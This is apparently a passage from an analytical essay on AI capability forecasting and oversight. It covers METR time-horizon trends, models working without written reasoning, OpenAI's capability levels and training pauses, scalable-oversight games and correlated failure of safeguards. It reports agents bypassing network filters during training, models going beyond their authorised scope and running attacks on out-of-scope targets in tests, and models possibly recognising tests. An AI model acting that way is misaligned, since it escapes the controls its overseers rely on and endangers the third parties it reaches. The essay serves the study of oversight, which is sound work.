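METR found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has sped up since 2024, and the doubling time is about four months in more recent estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

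At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months of progress, and the gap between METR's lowest and highest figures for Sol corresponds to about 18 months. So the trend is much better established than any one model's position on it.

AI time horizons can double at a steady rate without ability growing steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. But above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the uneven difficulty of shorter tasks doesn't account for the recent growth.

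Models have passed some limits well ahead of forecasts. Developers often watch for misconduct by reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), so it matters how much a model can do without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, can complete without written reasoning at between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade.

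In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. Models' results on AISI's own cyber tests were ahead of the earlier trend.

Outsiders usually measure public models, while the most capable ones are still inside the companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation that included three recent unreleased models. METR found that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributes most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view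 that progress hadn't sped up apart from one jump. The public report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk.

In the earlier example of an agent whose chance of success starts at 1% and doubles every four months, incentives stopped working after about nine months. If that chance doubled every two months instead, they would stop working after about four and a half months.

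### When a developer decides that its limits no longer hold

OpenAI sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability at launch, which it did as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the more dangerous "Critical" level. In between, OpenAI could say only that it couldn't rule out that level.

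The company also stopped work several times. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company also said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Later that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

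These decisions show that a developer can notice that its controls are inadequate and accept a setback in response. But the two training pauses came after agents had escaped, so OpenAI learned where the limits were by seeing agents cross them. The shelved release comes closer to supporting the case for early systems, because OpenAI acted on a test before the public had the model.

Staying within bounds during a test is weaker evidence about a model than going out of bounds, because the model may have recognised the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes separate AISI simulations in which a pre-release Astra without OpenAI's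 cyber filters completed attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra therefore looks safer than Sol in one test and more dangerous in the other. Both results can be right, because the tests differed in their tasks and safeguards, but neither supports a general claim about what Astra will do.

A result of 0% also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior in a 100-run test.

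### Guards weaker than the agent

A developer that can't measure an agent's limits exactly might still estimate whether its guards are good enough. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play guards and opponents in four games. They related performance to each model's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point in every 11 games.

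They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the guard started 400 points below the system it had to control. The guard could work in stages, by checking a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one still. With the best number of stages, the estimates were:

| Game | The guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
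| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system contained | 9.4% |

Debate's rate looks best of the four, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

These figures are rough because the games were simple, the opponents were models prompted to misbehave, and the estimates assume that the fitted trends continue. The differences between games may be more useful than the percentages. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while extra ability gave debaters almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the guard. A developer could use such results to choose tasks in which guards keep up with attackers as both become more capable.

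Engels and colleagues also give a formula for how long control lasts. If each new generation of systems brings a chance p of losing control for good, and a generation lasts τ months, the chance of still having control falls to one half after

τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p) months.

With a generation every four months, that is about 26 months if p is 10%, and about four months if p is 48%, roughly the failure rate in Debate.

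### Checks that fail together

Companies usually combine monitors, audits, permissions and human approval, hoping that one check catches what another misses. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that combining checks works in human institutions because overseers are roughly as capable as the people they oversee.

Rost's example is a central bank. Its reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can question its leaders, compare inflation with the target and have the leaders replaced. A weakness in one of these checks doesn't spread to the others. He then considers a superintelligent system with a role in government. People can understand its reasons, judge its answers and know when to punish it only if they can evaluate what it does, so if they can't, the checks fail together. He assumes throughout that the system is at least trying to do its job, so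 a hostile one would presumably be harder to oversee.

Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of misconduct, so together they miss one case in 1,000. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the agent has become too capable for any of the checks to catch. The overall chance of missing misconduct is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. A fourth check that also misses 10% would reduce it only to 5.01%.

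Rost calls a gap in capability "radical" when it undermines checks that work under smaller gaps, so his conclusion is partly true by definition. He responds to the related complaint that he judges superintelligence by standards it was bound to fail by showing that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. His main point for mechanism design is that seemingly separate checks can depend on one shared ability.

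Some checks don't depend on how capable the agent is. Freivalds' test works however clever the agent is, and cutting the power to a computer doesn't require anyone to understand the program running on it. Rost thinks sanctions are the easiest part of accountability to preserve, provided the agent can't get around them. A developer should therefore care more about whether some of its checks would still work if nobody could follow the agent's reasoning than about how many checks it has.

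### Reasons to think the limits are still usable

The fast trends may exaggerate what AI systems can do outside tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Naam attributes the gap to the tests, which favour tidy tasks with automatic scoring, while real work is messy.

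Naam's evidence contrasts with METR's report on Anthropic, but the two can be reconciled, because an AI system can speed up research a great deal as an assistant without being able to finish long projects alone. Naam also used little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published the same kind of detail.

If he is right, people may have more time before AI systems can run ambitious plans without help. That only partly supports the case for early systems, which also depends on systems becoming useful before they become dangerous. If progress is slow on messy research but fast on tidy tasks like hacking, an agent may be able to break its mechanism before it can do much to make later systems safe.

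Better tests also help. METR's longer tasks measure abilities that its older ones couldn't, and OpenAI built its test for out-of-scope behaviour because an incident had shown what to look for. But new tests go out of date too. Astra already scored close to the maximum on the test of unwritten reasoning, which made its horizon harder to estimate.

A wide enough safety margin makes exact measurement less important. Mina's 2,000-hour defences kept the agent's chance of success safely below 5% only if METR's lowest figure for Sol was right. If she strengthened them to 9,000 hours, the chance would stay below 5% even if Sol's horizon were 270 hours. She could then use Sol without knowing which figure was right, although the extra restrictions would probably make it less useful.

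How long that margin lasts still depends on the measurement. Sol may become more capable with better tools or other agents to work with, but the bigger change comes when Mina replaces it with a newer model. With horizons doubling every four months, the 9,000-hour defences would hold against new models for about a year and a half if Sol's true horizon is 11.3 hours. If its true horizon is 270 hours, the next model would probably be too strong for them.
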